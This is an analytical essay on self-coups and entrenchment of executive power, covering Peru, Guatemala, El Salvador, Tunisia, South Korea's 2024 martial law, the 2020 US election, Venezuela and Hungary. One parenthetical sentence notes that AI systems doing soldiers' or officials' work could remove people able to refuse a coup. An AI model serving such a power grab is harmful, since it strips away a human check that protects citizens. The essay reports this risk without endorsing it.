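Fujimori had sharply reduced inflation, so officers could reasonably expect the public to accept his self-coup. He also reached an understanding with the generals before announcing it, and closed the court most likely to rule against him. Serrano had much less popular support, and his opponents had had a year to think about what happened in Peru.

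El Salvador is an exception to the rule that a self-coup succeeds when the military supports it. In 2020 President Nayib Bukele entered the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police to demand approval of a loan for his security plan, and threatened to dissolve it within a week. The army stood by him, but he withdrew the threat when the Supreme Court ruled that he had violated the constitution. He gained control of both the legislature and the court the following year, when his party won a large majority and voted to replace the court's constitutional judges.

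### What each officer expects the others to do

An officer ordered to close a parliament may go to prison if he obeys and the president loses. If he refuses and the president wins, he will probably lose his career and perhaps his freedom. The outcome depends largely on what other officers do, so each officer has to guess whether the others will obey.

Let *p* be the officer's estimate of the chance that the self-coup will succeed. Let *O* be the harm to him if he obeys a president who loses, and *R* the harm if he refuses one who wins. Leaving his conscience aside, obeying is the safer choice when *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*O*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *O*/(*O* + *R*). If the two harms are equal, he obeys when he thinks success is more likely than failure. If going to prison for obeying would be three times as bad for him as being dismissed for refusing, he obeys only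 when he thinks the chance of success is above three in four.

An army can back a president at the start of the week and abandon him by the end, even if no officer's opinion of him has changed. A court ruling, a minister's resignation or a televised vote lowers everyone's estimate of his chances at once, and each person knows that the others have seen it too. A president can use the same effect in his favor by putting tanks on the street and the generals' endorsement on television before anyone has time to object.

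Civilians in the president's own camp make similar calculations. Chin and Wright write in Asia Times that success depends on coordinating many people, including party allies as well as military elites, and that most self-coups fail when members of these groups defect. Crowds can cause defections by making soldiers nervous. (AI systems that did the work of soldiers or officials could reduce the number of people able to refuse.)

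### Tunisia in 2021 and Peru in 2022

On 25 July 2021, President Kais Saied of Tunisia dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, citing an emergency clause in the constitution. Soldiers blocked the gates of parliament that night and turned away its speaker. Parliament was unpopular, and crowds celebrated in the streets. The constitution gave a constitutional court the job of reviewing such emergencies, but politicians had never managed to set it up, so no institution could issue the kind of ruling that had hurt Serrano.

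Saied then widened his control in stages. He began ruling by decree in September 2021, and in 2022 he dissolved the body that oversaw judges, dismissed dozens of them, and won a low-turnout referendum on a new constitution. In 2024 he won another term after the authorities kept most of his serious rivals off the ballot.

Pedro Castillo of Peru also announced his self-coup on television, on 7 December 2022, hours before Congress was due to vote on removing him. He declared Congress dissolved, imposed a curfew and said he would rule by decree until a new congress could write a constitution. But no tanks appeared, and ministers began resigning almost at once. The armed forces and police issued a joint statement refusing to support him, and Congress removed him that afternoon. Police arrested him as he tried to reach the Mexican embassy.

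Castillo was unpopular, but Congress was even less popular and his self-coup still failed, so contempt for the legislature can't be enough to make one work. Saied had soldiers at parliament's gates before his opponents could organise, whereas Castillo seems to have made a speech and hoped that soldiers would follow. The army publicly refused, which persuaded anyone still undecided not to back him.

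### South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol had prepared more thoroughly than Castillo. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, reports that plans for martial law existed by March 2024 and that the commanders of the units involved attended secret meetings that year, occasionally with Yoon. He had placed former pupils of his high school in key positions in the army, police and intelligence service. Judges later found that he had also tried to create a pretext. About two months before the declaration, the military flew drones into North Korea to "manufacture" a crisis, according to AFP's *South Korea cuts ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol's jail term for drone flights* (2026).

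Yoon's conservative party was a minority in the National Assembly, and he accused the opposition of "anti-state" activity. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, so he had to stop lawmakers from voting. The times below come from the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*, Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*, and *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* (2024).

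| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:27, 3 December | Yoon declares martial law on television. |
| 23:00 | A decree takes effect that bans all political activity, including the Assembly's, and puts the media under military control. Police start to control the Assembly's entrances. |
| Midnight | About 60 of the 300 lawmakers are inside, and staff are barricading the doors. Special forces later break windows to get in. |
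| About 01:00, 4 December | The 190 lawmakers present vote 190–0 to demand an end to martial law. |
| About 04:30 | Yoon says on television that he will lift it. |

Hundreds of citizens had hurried to the Assembly, where they blocked military vehicles with their bodies and helped lawmakers get in. The speaker had to climb a wall to enter. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey to the building and asked people to come and defend it. Troops got into the building but never reached the main chamber.

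Accounts differ on who stopped the takeover. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* argues that apparently only the soldiers' self-restraint prevented it from being completed. GIGA says the attempt failed only because opposition parties and civil society resisted so quickly. It also reports that some soldiers refused orders or deliberately stalled, while significant parts of the units complied. These explanations fit together fairly well, because the crowd's presence meant that soldiers would have had to use force on unarmed people and elected politicians to clear the chamber, with reporters broadcasting live.

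The attempt was also badly organised. The troops mobilised late, which gave lawmakers time to enter, and Yoon sent more of them to three National Election Commission buildings than to the Assembly because he wanted evidence for a baseless theory that previous elections had been fraudulent. According to GIGA, a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* confidently argues that Koreans would have forced an end to martial law within days or weeks even without the vote. This can't be tested, but troops who were unwilling to hurt a few hundred people at midnight might also have refused to hurt hundreds of thousands a week later.

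Like Fujimori, Yoon had the agreement of senior commanders, but he lacked the support of the soldiers at the National Assembly's doors and of his own party. Chin and Wright call it very unusual that he seemingly acted without the support of party leaders. Eighteen of the party's 108 lawmakers joined the vote against him. Foreign governments had little effect on the result because their responses were muted.

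38 North's *K-Coup and its Limits* (2025) suggests that leaders may increasingly imitate liberal language and sideline the legislature instead of relying on the army. Yoon's attempt fits only part of this prediction, since he said he was protecting the constitutional order but relied on special forces.

### Impeachment and the court judgments

Politicians find it easier to refuse to join a self-coup than to punish their own party's leader for attempting one. Yoon's party boycotted the first impeachment vote on 7 December, and the vote failed. A poll published on 13 December found that 85% of Koreans disapproved of his actions. The next day, a second impeachment motion passed with 204 votes, four more than necessary, and suspended him from office. Yoon then stayed in his residence, guarded by hundreds of security agents, until investigators detained him in January 2025. On 4 April the Constitutional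 Court unanimously removed him.

On 19 February 2026, a Seoul district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judge reasoned that a president can commit this crime by paralysing constitutional institutions, and that the essence of the case was that "troops were sent to the National Assembly", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-President Yoon found guilty of leading insurrection, sentenced to life* (2026). Yonhap's *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that in September a court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years for sending the troops and organising teams to arrest politicians.

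These prison sentences raise the penalty for obeying a president who loses, and so should make future commanders more cautious. But they could also give a commander who has already sent in his troops more reason to make sure that the president wins, since he knows that failure means prison.

Yoon's life sentence is under appeal, and The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) gives 26 January 2027 as the date of the ruling. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, while Yoon maintains that he meant only to warn the opposition. In the latest judgment against him, on 4 December 2026, an appeals court cut his sentence in the drone case from 30 years to 23, and his lawyers said they would appeal.

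One of Yoon's convictions became final in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation and resisting arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). In November, the same court called the declaration of martial law unconstitutional and illegal in its ruling on former Prime Minister Han Duck-soo (Anews, 2026, *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence*).

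Ministers' objections, unlike those of soldiers or lawmakers, could do little to stop Yoon once he was willing to ignore the rules. Lower courts had treated Han's proposal to convene the cabinet as help for Yoon, but the Supreme Court disagreed, finding that the meeting was little more than a formality that couldn't have constrained the president, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*. Yoon went on television as soon as he had a quorum.

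### Was Trump's effort to stay in office a self-coup?

After Donald Trump lost the 2020 election, he pressed Justice Department officials to declare that there had been irregularities, asked state officials to reopen their counts, and urged Vice President Mike Pence to set aside the results when Congress counted the electoral votes on 6 January 2021. Pence refused. That day Trump told a rally to fight and march to the Capitol, and his supporters stormed the building and delayed the count by several hours.

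Scholars who call this a self-coup attempt give different reasons. Chin and Wright cite the pressure on officials. Pion-Berlin and colleagues emphasise the attack on the Capitol, and argue that Trump instigated an organised, illegal and coercive attempt to stop another branch of government from doing its work. They note that he had invited supporters to Washington weeks earlier, and that participants in the attack later said they were following his instructions.

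There is a reasonable case against the label. Trump also told the crowd to protest "peacefully and patriotically", and he denies any wrongdoing. The Senate acquitted him in his impeachment trial, although 57 of the 100 senators voted to convict. Federal prosecutors charged him in 2023 with conspiring to overturn the result but dropped the case after he won the 2024 election, so no jury has ruled on it. People sometimes use the label "dissident coup" instead, which places the initiative with the crowd. Wikipedia's *Coup d'état* defines it as a coup by nominal protesters without backing from any military or police unit.

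Together, the pressure on officials and the storming of the Capitol make a plausible case that Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election was an attempted self-coup, as long as the definition doesn't require the leader to suspend the constitution or use the army. The pressure is well documented, but it's debatable whether it amounted to coercion, which Pion-Berlin and colleagues' definition requires. The storming of the Capitol was plainly coercive, but tying it to Trump requires an inference about his intent.

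Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that Trump's attempt was bound to fail without military backing. Senior officers had signalled for months that they would stay out of politics, and on 12 January the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the troops in a letter that Joe Biden would be inaugurated. But nobody is known to have ordered the army to close Congress. The closest thing to such an order that Pion-Berlin and colleagues found was Trump telling the acting defence secretary to do whatever was necessary to protect the demonstrators. The refusals Trump met were mostly civilian, from state officials, the Justice Department and his own vice-president.

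### How often do self-coups succeed?

More than four in five self-coups by democratically elected leaders succeed, compared with about half of ordinary coups, according to Chin and Wright. The Cline Center's counts, which include some self-coups, imply a 54% success rate for coups in general. Zhu counts 64 successes among 83 autocoups, or 77%.

Zhu's figure measures overstaying in office, mostly outside democracies, so it is not the independent confirmation it appears to be. The success rate varies a lot by method. All ten leaders who removed term limits succeeded, as did all seven who declared themselves leader for life. Zhu's table shows no successes among three leaders who refused to accept an election defeat, although he writes in the text that one in four succeeded.

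Pion-Berlin and colleagues found a much lower success rate in presidential democracies, where two of seven self-coups succeeded, compared with 18 of 21 under dictatorships. Both attempts they found in parliamentary democracies succeeded, which makes four successes and five failures in democracies overall. Chin and Wright's list of 46 must contain at least 37 successes and at most nine failures. That is at least 33 more successes, but at most four more failures, than Pion-Berlin and colleagues found in democracies.

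The likely reason is that Chin and Wright count illegal attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections, which often work and get little news coverage. If so, the rate of four in five is a poor guide to the chances of a president who sends troops into parliament. What counts as failure is also debatable. Pion-Berlin and colleagues classify Bukele's attempt as a failure even though he stayed in power, while also saying a leader whose attempt fails must relinquish power. Chin and Wright found only one leader, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup.

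Since failure usually ends a leader's career, most leaders who expect to fail never attempt a self-coup. Suppose 20 of 100 presidents would have a 90% chance of success and the other 80 would have a 20% chance. If only the first group tried, nine in ten self-coups would succeed, but if all 100 tried, about a third would. A high success rate among attempts is therefore weak evidence of how easily an average president could succeed.

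Soldiers, like presidents, choose when to act. Zhu modelled ordinary coups in two linked steps, whether anyone makes an attempt and whether it succeeds, and found that the expected chance of success significantly affects the number of attempts. Choosing a good moment therefore doesn't by itself explain why presidents succeed more often than soldiers. Zhu adds that incumbents control state resources, can move slowly, and can often make their actions look legal. A president can also shelve a plan more safely than officers, who may have to act before someone betrays them.

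At least one abandoned plan for a self-coup has come to light. While South Korea's Constitutional Court was deciding whether to remove President Park Geun-hye in 2017, her defence minister had the military draft a martial law plan in case she returned to office. The draft included ways to keep the National Assembly from reaching the quorum needed to overturn martial law. The court removed her, the plan was never carried out, and no list of failed self-coups includes it. The Cline Center counts coup conspiracies that never became attempts, but nobody has published a comparable count of abandoned self-coups.

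Leaders who think they are about to lose power anyway are less selective about when to attempt a self-coup, because they have little to gain by waiting for better odds. Castillo faced a removal vote on the day of his attempt, and Serrano feared impeachment. Yoon's former defence minister has testified that Yoon linked the timing of martial law to opposition moves against his wife, who was suspected of stock manipulation. Fujimori and Saied were under no comparable pressure and had time to secure the army's support first. Five cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that desperate presidents, who may be the most likely to try a sudden self-coup, have worse odds than the average implies.

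## How were checks on the president removed in Venezuela?

In 1992 Hugo Chávez, then a lieutenant-colonel, led a failed coup against Venezuela's elected government. He won the presidential election of December 1998, by 16 points according to the International Republican Institute's *Venezuela’s 1998 Presidential, Legislative and Gubernatorial Elections* (2021). Over the next 14 years he took control of the courts, the electoral authority, the state oil company and much of the media, largely through votes and legislation. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, kept that control after most voters had turned against him.

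### The 1999 constituent assembly

Chávez's alliance won only about a third of the vote in the congressional election held a month before he was elected president. The 1961 constitution barred presidents from immediate re-election, and any change to it had to start in Congress. Congress had also removed a president as recently as 1993 (Zambrano 2019, *The Constitutional Path to Dictatorship in Venezuela*).

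Chávez bypassed the 1961 constitution's amendment rules through what Riedl and colleagues call plebiscitary override. Within hours of taking office in February 1999, he decreed a referendum on electing a constituent assembly, a separate body that would write a new constitution. The 1961 constitution did not provide for such an assembly, but the Supreme Court allowed the referendum on the grounds that the people's sovereignty stood above the amendment rules. The court did strike out a phrase giving the assembly "originating" authority, which could have placed it above every existing institution. In April, more than 80% of those voting said yes, although more than 60% of registered voters did not vote, according to the OAS's *Report of the Electoral Observation Mission in the Republic of Venezuela* (2000).

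The assembly had 131 seats. Voters in 24 regional districts filled 104 of them, the whole country voted as a single district for another 24, and indigenous communities chose three. People voted for individual names, and those with the most votes won. The Carter Center's *Observing Political Change in Venezuela* gives Chávez's side 122 seats and the opposition six, on about 38% of the vote. Leaving out the indigenous seats, and assuming that Chávez's side received the remaining 62%, the result looks like this:

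| | Share of votes | Seats won | Seats in proportion to votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chávez's side | 62% | 122 (95%) | 79 |
| Opposition | 38% | 6 (5%) | 49 |

In a state with five seats, for example, each voter could choose five candidates. If 62% of voters chose the same five government candidates, the government won all five seats, because no opposition candidate could get more than 38%. In a dozen states, the opposition received at least 40% of the vote but no seats.

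The national district gave the opposition a better chance, because voters could choose only ten names for its 24 seats. If the government's voters had divided evenly between two lists of ten, each of its 20 candidates would have had the support of 31% of voters, and an opposition united behind a single list of ten would have beaten them all with 38%. But 93 candidates ran nationally, 73 of them outside the government's list. If opposition voters had spread their votes evenly among those 73, each would have had the support of only about 5% of voters.

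Chávez's side gave supporters cheat sheets (*chuletas*) listing the names to mark. Most opposition candidates ran as individuals to avoid being associated with the discredited traditional parties. They won four national seats, which the Carter Center attributes entirely to the government listing only 20 names for 24 seats.

Other counts differ a little. Human Rights Watch gives Chávez's supporters 121 seats, and Caracas Chronicles' *The Long Journey of the 1999 Constitution* (2019) puts the other candidates' share of the vote at 22.1%. Even with that lower share, proportional representation would have given those candidates about 28 seats.

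Zambrano blames the outcome on the theory that a simple majority in a referendum can override a constitution. The electoral rule probably mattered as much. With 79 of the assembly's 131 seats, Chávez would have lost his majority if 14 members had defected, and his coalition was mixed. With 122 seats, he could lose 56 members and still have a majority. Colombia's constituent assembly of 1991 was also created outside the normal amendment rules and cut short the term of a sitting Congress, but no party had a majority in the assembly and no president came to dominate the country through it.

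### What the assembly did with its power

The assembly had six months to write a constitution, but it first moved to limit the other branches of government. In August 1999 it declared itself superior to them, proclaimed a "judicial emergency" and stopped Congress from holding its normal sessions. The Supreme Court accepted the emergency decree, and its president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned in protest, saying the court had "committed suicide" to avoid being killed. The assembly also considered suspending governors and mayors, but dropped the idea after criticism at home and abroad.

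In December, 72% of voters approved the new constitution on a turnout of about 45%. It lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, allowed one immediate re-election, abolished the Senate and ended the legislature's say over military promotions. It also strengthened human rights protections and let voters recall elected officials, so people who cared about democracy had reasons to vote for it.

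The assembly then appointed the officials who were supposed to check the president: the judges of the new Supreme Tribunal, the attorney general, the comptroller, the ombudsman and the electoral council. It ignored the nomination procedures in the constitution it had just written. It also dissolved Congress and gave lawmaking to a commission of 21 people, 11 of them unelected. The government called the appointments temporary, but a year later the key posts still had no permanent holders.

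Brewer-Carías, in *The 1999 Venezuelan Constitution-Making Process*, calls these events an endless coup d'état. He was one of the few opposition members of the assembly, so he was not a neutral observer, but the Carter Center gives a similar account. Landau (2013), in *Constitution-Making Gone Wrong*, argues that a specialised assembly with a lot of public participation, which constitutional experts often recommend, can make the worst outcome more likely. A movement at the height of its popularity can fill a new assembly with its supporters, whereas an ordinary legislature usually includes people elected at another time or under another rule.

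### A failed coup and what Chávez did with it

In November 2001 Chávez used powers delegated by the new legislature to issue 49 decrees with the force of law, some of which made major changes to land ownership and the oil industry. Business leaders and the largest union federation organised strikes against them. In April 2002 he dismissed managers of the state oil company, PDVSA, live on television. On 11 April a huge march headed for the presidential palace, gunfire killed about 19 people, and senior officers forced Chávez out.

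The officers installed Pedro Carmona, the head of the main business association. He promised elections within a year, which makes this a promissory coup in Bermeo's terms, but he also dissolved the legislature and dismissed the Supreme Tribunal. Crowds and loyal troops brought Chávez back within two days.

The coup let Chávez present his opponents as enemies of democracy, and it showed him which officers to remove. A strike that stopped most oil production from December 2002 similarly showed him which employees to remove from PDVSA, the state oil company. He dismissed about 18,000, nearly half the workforce, and put loyal managers in charge. The company had guarded its independence from politicians, but it now paid for social programmes that the president controlled, just as oil prices began to rise.

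Chávez's opponents next tried to recall him. The electoral council rejected their first petition in September 2003 and then challenged hundreds of thousands of signatures on the second. By the vote in August 2004, the social programmes had been running for over a year, and he won with 59%. A legislator from his party had published the names of the people who signed, and many of them later said they had lost public jobs because of it.

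The constituent assembly had chosen the members of the Supreme Tribunal, but in August 2002 a narrow majority of them refused to put four officers on trial for the coup against Chávez. In May 2004 his allies in the legislature enlarged the court from 20 seats to 32 and allowed a simple majority of legislators to choose justices if repeated attempts to reach two thirds failed. Five existing seats were also vacant, so they could appoint 17 of the 32 justices, a majority.

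The main opposition parties withdrew from the December 2005 legislative election days before the vote. They said that fingerprint scanners threatened ballot secrecy, and they stayed out even after the electoral council agreed to remove the scanners. Only about a quarter of voters took part, and Chávez's allies won all 167 seats. The boycott, which was meant to discredit the election, left the government free to appoint whom it liked and pass any law it wanted for five years.

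The opposition was only partly responsible for the loss of checks on the president. Chávez's side had taken over the high court and the electoral council in 1999, before the coup, the strike and the boycott, so the opposition had good reason to distrust both institutions. Its mistake was to give up the positions it still held. It lost its allies in the army through the coup, the oil company through the strike, and the legislature through the boycott.

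### Autocratic legalism

*Autocratic Legalism in Venezuela* (Corrales, 2015) describes how the government used this control. *Autocratic legalism* is Corrales's term for the use, abuse and non-use of the law to serve the executive.

*Use* means passing laws that give the president power at the expense of everyone else. Under Chávez, the legislature passed four enabling laws that each let him rule by decree for a time. In many of the other laws on Corrales's list, the clause that strengthened the president was hidden among clauses that gave something to citizens or local groups. The opposition found it hard to challenge these laws in court because the legislature had passed them by the proper procedure.

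*Abuse* means applying a law selectively. In 2007 the government refused to renew the licence of RCTV, a popular private television network that had supported the 2002 coup. The state had the power to decide on licences, but it renewed the licence of Venevisión, a rival that had also been hostile to Chávez in 2002 and had since toned down its coverage. Other owners could infer that they were expected to do the same. By Corrales's count, the independent share of television channels fell from 88% in 1998 to 46% in 2014.

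*Non-use* means leaving a law unenforced when the government breaks it. For example, the electoral council let the ruling party exceed the limits on campaign spending and airtime. Corrales counted more than 45 types of irregularity over 16 elections. The courts offered no remedy. He cites a study of 45,474 Supreme Tribunal rulings since 2005 that found none against the government. Many of those cases can't have involved the government, but a court with any independence would surely have ruled against it at least once in nine years.

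Non-use is ordinary lawbreaking by people who know that no judge will stop them. It became possible only because legal changes had already brought the judges under control.

Voters could still block Chávez in December 2007, when they narrowly rejected his proposed changes to 69 articles of the constitution, including an end to presidential term limits. He accepted the result. The constitution didn't allow a rejected "reform" to be resubmitted during the same legislature, so in February 2009 the government held a second vote on abolishing term limits, this time as an "amendment". This version also removed term limits for governors, mayors and legislators, which gave them a reason to campaign for it, and it passed with about 55% of the vote. Chávez won another term in 2012 but died in March 2013.

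### Maduro rules without a majority

Chávez received 63% of the vote in 2006 and 55% in 2012. Maduro won the April 2013 election to succeed him with 51%, a margin of 1.5 points. Corrales argues that a ruling party losing electoral support turns to repression because it is running out of ways to win votes and already has the tools to repress. He adds that Venezuela had bought the silence of many neighbouring governments with subsidised oil. In early 2014 the authorities detained more than 3,100 people and forcibly broke up 34% of protests, compared with 7% in the worst year under Chávez.

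Corrales published his article in April 2015, so later events are a fair test of it. That December the opposition won the legislative election with 56% of the vote and 112 of the 167 seats, just enough for the two-thirds majority it needed to replace judges and election officials. It was helped by an electoral law that Chávez's party had designed to favor whoever came first.

The outgoing legislature spent its last weeks appointing 13 new justices. The Supreme Tribunal then suspended three newly elected opposition members over alleged vote-buying, which ended the opposition's two-thirds majority. When the new legislature seated them anyway, the court held it in contempt and declared its acts void. In 2016 the opposition tried to recall Maduro, but that October lower courts found fraud in its first round of signatures and the electoral council suspended the process. Delaying the vote past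 January 2017 would keep Maduro's government in power even if he lost, because his vice-president would then serve out the term.

On 29 March 2017 the Supreme Tribunal announced that it would exercise the legislature's powers. Critics called this a self-coup, and even the attorney general, until then a loyal supporter of the government, called it a break with the constitutional order. The court withdrew that part of the ruling within three days. The ruling was sudden and plainly unlawful, but it came from a court rather than the president and mostly made explicit what the contempt rulings had already achieved. Those earlier rulings stayed in force, so the legislature still couldn't pass a valid law.

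During the months of protests that followed, in which more than 100 people died, Maduro called a constituent assembly of his own without holding a referendum on whether to have one. *Constitution-Making and Authoritarianism in Venezuela* (Landau 2018) compares the assemblies of 1999 and 2017 to Marx's tragedy and farce. Chávez had needed an electoral rule that magnified his majority, but Maduro needed one that could turn a minority of votes into a majority of seats. Most municipalities got one seat and most state capitals two, whatever their population, and groups such as workers and pensioners filled about a third of the assembly. The opposition boycotted the election, so Zambrano overstates the exclusion in writing that only Maduro's supporters could vote. But under those rules the opposition might well have lost even with most of the votes.

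The 2017 assembly never produced a constitution. But it took powers that allowed it to replace the legislature (la diaria, *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela*, 2026). Its first president, Delcy Rodríguez, now governs the country.

Freedom House lowered Venezuela from Free to Partly Free after Chávez's first year and to Not Free after the events of 2016. This one takeover therefore accounts for two of Svolik's downgrades.

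### The 2024 election

The opposition mostly boycotted the 2018 presidential election after the authorities barred its main parties and candidates. It took part in 2024, but the authorities barred its most popular politician, María Corina Machado, so she campaigned for Edmundo González, a little-known retired diplomat.

The electoral council declared Maduro the winner with about 52% of the vote but never published results by polling station (Gamba, 2026, *Venezuela's acting president deflects questions about elections*). Venezuelan voting machines print a tally that party witnesses can take away. Opposition volunteers collected and published tallies from more than four fifths of the machines, which showed González with about 67% and Maduro with 30%. Maduro asked the Supreme Tribunal to settle the matter, and it confirmed his victory. González went into exile.

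The tallies are strong evidence that Maduro lost, and the government never published its own. He stayed in office because the court, the electoral council and the army all still supported him.

### After the US seizure of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The institutions he had relied on stayed in place. The Supreme Tribunal ordered his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over for a renewable 90-day period, and the army backed her, according to B1 TV's *Delcy Rodriguez a fost învestită președinte interimar în Venezuela* (2026). Her brother Jorge, the president of the National Assembly, swore her in.

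Delcy Rodríguez still governs as acting president, under heavy American influence. In February, the United States controlled Venezuela's oil sales and the income from them, according to Perfil's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero sin fecha*. When asked in May when there would be an election, she replied, "I don't know, someday".

Since August her government has been negotiating with members of the legislature that the opposition won in 2015. Infobae's *Rubio ve cerca la creación de un consejo electoral* (2026) reports that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio expects a new Supreme Tribunal by mid-December, then a new electoral council, then a declaration that the presidency is vacant, and an election within six months of that declaration. The tribunal and the council are among the bodies that the constituent assembly filled with Chávez's supporters in 1999.

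The court is behind that schedule. A committee of 11 legislators and 12 civil society representatives is choosing candidates for all 32 seats and expects to deliver its shortlist around 17 December, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Court Shortlist Due Near 17 Dec* (2026). A second body then narrows the list, and the National Assembly makes the final choice. Jorge Rodríguez presides over the Assembly, and most of the opposition boycotted its election. Venezuelan civil society groups warn that the renewal may be cosmetic, as Global Voices' *Venezuela’s transition journey* (2026) reports, although one opposition legislator says there is reason for hope.

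Machado returned to Venezuela in October and wants a presidential election in 2027. She rejects the government's plan to hold regional elections first, according to MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026). As of 3 December 2026, nobody had set a date for the presidential vote.

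## How did Orbán entrench his party in Hungary, and why did he still lose in 2026?

In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won 53% of the vote and 263 of the 386 seats (68%) in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. Parliament could change the constitution by a two-thirds vote, so Orbán didn't need a constituent assembly like Chávez's. He could take the route that Riedl and colleagues call legislative capture.

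### How 53% of the vote became 68% of the seats

In 1989 the outgoing Communists and the opposition negotiated an electoral law without knowing how popular any party would be. The law combined single-member constituencies with party lists but had no mechanism to make seats proportional to votes, so the largest party usually won a much larger share of seats than of votes. In 1994 the Socialists won 54% of the seats with 33% of the vote, and together with their liberal coalition partners they held 72% of the seats. To calm fears that they would rewrite the constitution by themselves, the two parties added a clause requiring four fifths of parliament to agree to any new one.

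By 2010 a financial crisis and a leaked admission of lying had discredited the Socialists, and the other opposition parties were small or new. Fidesz won 173 of the 176 constituencies. The four-fifths clause didn't stop the party, because parliament could delete the clause with a two-thirds vote, and Fidesz did so early on. The deletion was in one of the 12 constitutional amendments that the Princeton sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele counts in Orbán's first year (*How Viktor Orbán Wins*, 2022).

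### The new constitution and the courts

Fidesz drafted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, behind closed doors. Parliament debated it for nine days and passed it on a party-line vote in April 2011. The government held no referendum on it.

Hungary has no upper house and its president has few powers, so the Constitutional Court was the main check on a party with two thirds of parliament. Fidesz first changed the nomination rules so that it could choose judges without the opposition's agreement. In October 2010 the court struck down a retroactive tax, and parliament responded by removing most of the court's power to review tax and budget laws. Parliament then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and lengthened their terms from nine years to 12. By 2013 Fidesz had chosen a majority of the judges. An amendment that year barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments,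 so when the judges rejected a law, Fidesz could save it by writing it into the constitution.

Parliament lowered the retirement age for judges in the ordinary courts from 70 to 62, which forced out well over 200 of them, many of them senior. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in November 2012 that this was unlawful age discrimination. The government then raised the age and offered the judges their jobs back, but others already held many of the senior posts. Parliament also ended the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, more than three years early, after he criticised the judicial reforms.

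Fidesz protected many of its changes with *cardinal laws*, which parliament can change only by a two-thirds vote. Hungary had such laws before 2010, mostly on rights and state institutions, but the Fundamental Law extended the requirement to subjects such as family policy and the basic rules on taxes and pensions. A cardinal law even set the constituency boundaries. A party that beat Fidesz with an ordinary majority could form a government but not change these laws.

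### How 45% of the vote became two thirds of the seats in 2014

The new constitution roughly halved the size of parliament, which was popular and gave Fidesz a reason to redraw every constituency. Of the 199 members, 106 now represent constituencies and 93 come from party lists. The smallest constituencies had about 60,000 voters and the largest about 90,000, and the larger ones were mostly in areas where the left was strong. A study that Scheppele cites found that if Fidesz and the left won the same number of votes on this map, Fidesz would finish ten seats ahead.

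Fidesz also abolished the second round of voting in constituencies, so a candidate could win with far less than half the vote. It kept an older rule that added the votes of losing candidates to their parties' list totals, and introduced what Scheppele calls "winner compensation", which also added the votes a winner didn't need. If a Fidesz candidate beats a Socialist by 20,000 votes to 12,000, the Socialist list receives the 12,000 losing votes, as before. The Fidesz candidate needed only 12,001 votes to win, so the Fidesz list receives the other 7,999.

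The government also gave ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries citizenship and the right to vote by post for party lists. About 95% of their votes went to Fidesz in 2014. Emigrants from Hungary, who were more likely to oppose Orbán, had to vote in person at an embassy or consulate.

| 2014 election | List votes | Constituencies | List seats | Total seats | Seats in proportion to votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
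| Fidesz | 45% | 96 | 37 | 133 | 89 |
| Centre-left alliance | 26% | 10 | 28 | 38 | 51 |
| Jobbik (far right) | 20% | 0 | 23 | 23 | 40 |
| LMP (green) | 5% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 11 |

Fidesz won 133 of the 199 seats, the minimum for the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. Most of its advantage came from the constituencies, where it won 91% of the seats because its opponents split the remaining votes. Its share of the list seats (40%) was slightly below its share of the vote. Scheppele estimates that two smaller rules also added seats, with winner compensation worth six and the postal votes from neighbouring countries 1.4. If either had been absent, Fidesz would have fallen short of two thirds.

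It is harder to say how much Fidesz gained from abolishing the second round. Its opponents together had more votes, but many Jobbik voters might have preferred Fidesz to a Socialist in a run-off. When Jobbik joined the left in a six-party alliance in 2022, most of its former voters switched to Fidesz.

The government kept changing the election rules as the opposition adapted. In 2020 it required any party with a national list to run candidates in at least 71 constituencies, up from 27, which made it harder for opposition parties to stand aside for one another without giving up their own lists. In 2021 it let people register to vote in constituencies where they didn't live. More than 157,000 people registered to vote away from their legal residence in 2022, and Scheppele suspects that Fidesz sent supporters to close contests. But officials counted these ballots together with emigrants' ballots,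 so nobody can measure the effect.

### Friendly media and long terms

Orbán brought most of the media under friendly control without jailing journalists. In 2010 the government stopped advertising in critical outlets and pressured private companies to do the same. A new media council controlled by Fidesz could impose ruinous fines. As outlets lost money, Orbán's friends bought many of them cheaply, and state advertising then returned. In 2018 loyal owners donated more than 500 outlets to a single foundation. During the 2022 campaign, the opposition's candidate for prime minister got five minutes on public television to present his programme.

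Hungary elects a parliament every four years, but many of Orbán's appointees had terms of six, nine or 12 years. Péter Polt, a founding member of Fidesz, was prosecutor general from 2010 to 2025 and never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle, according to Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* Parliament then made him president of the Constitutional Court, with a term until 2037.

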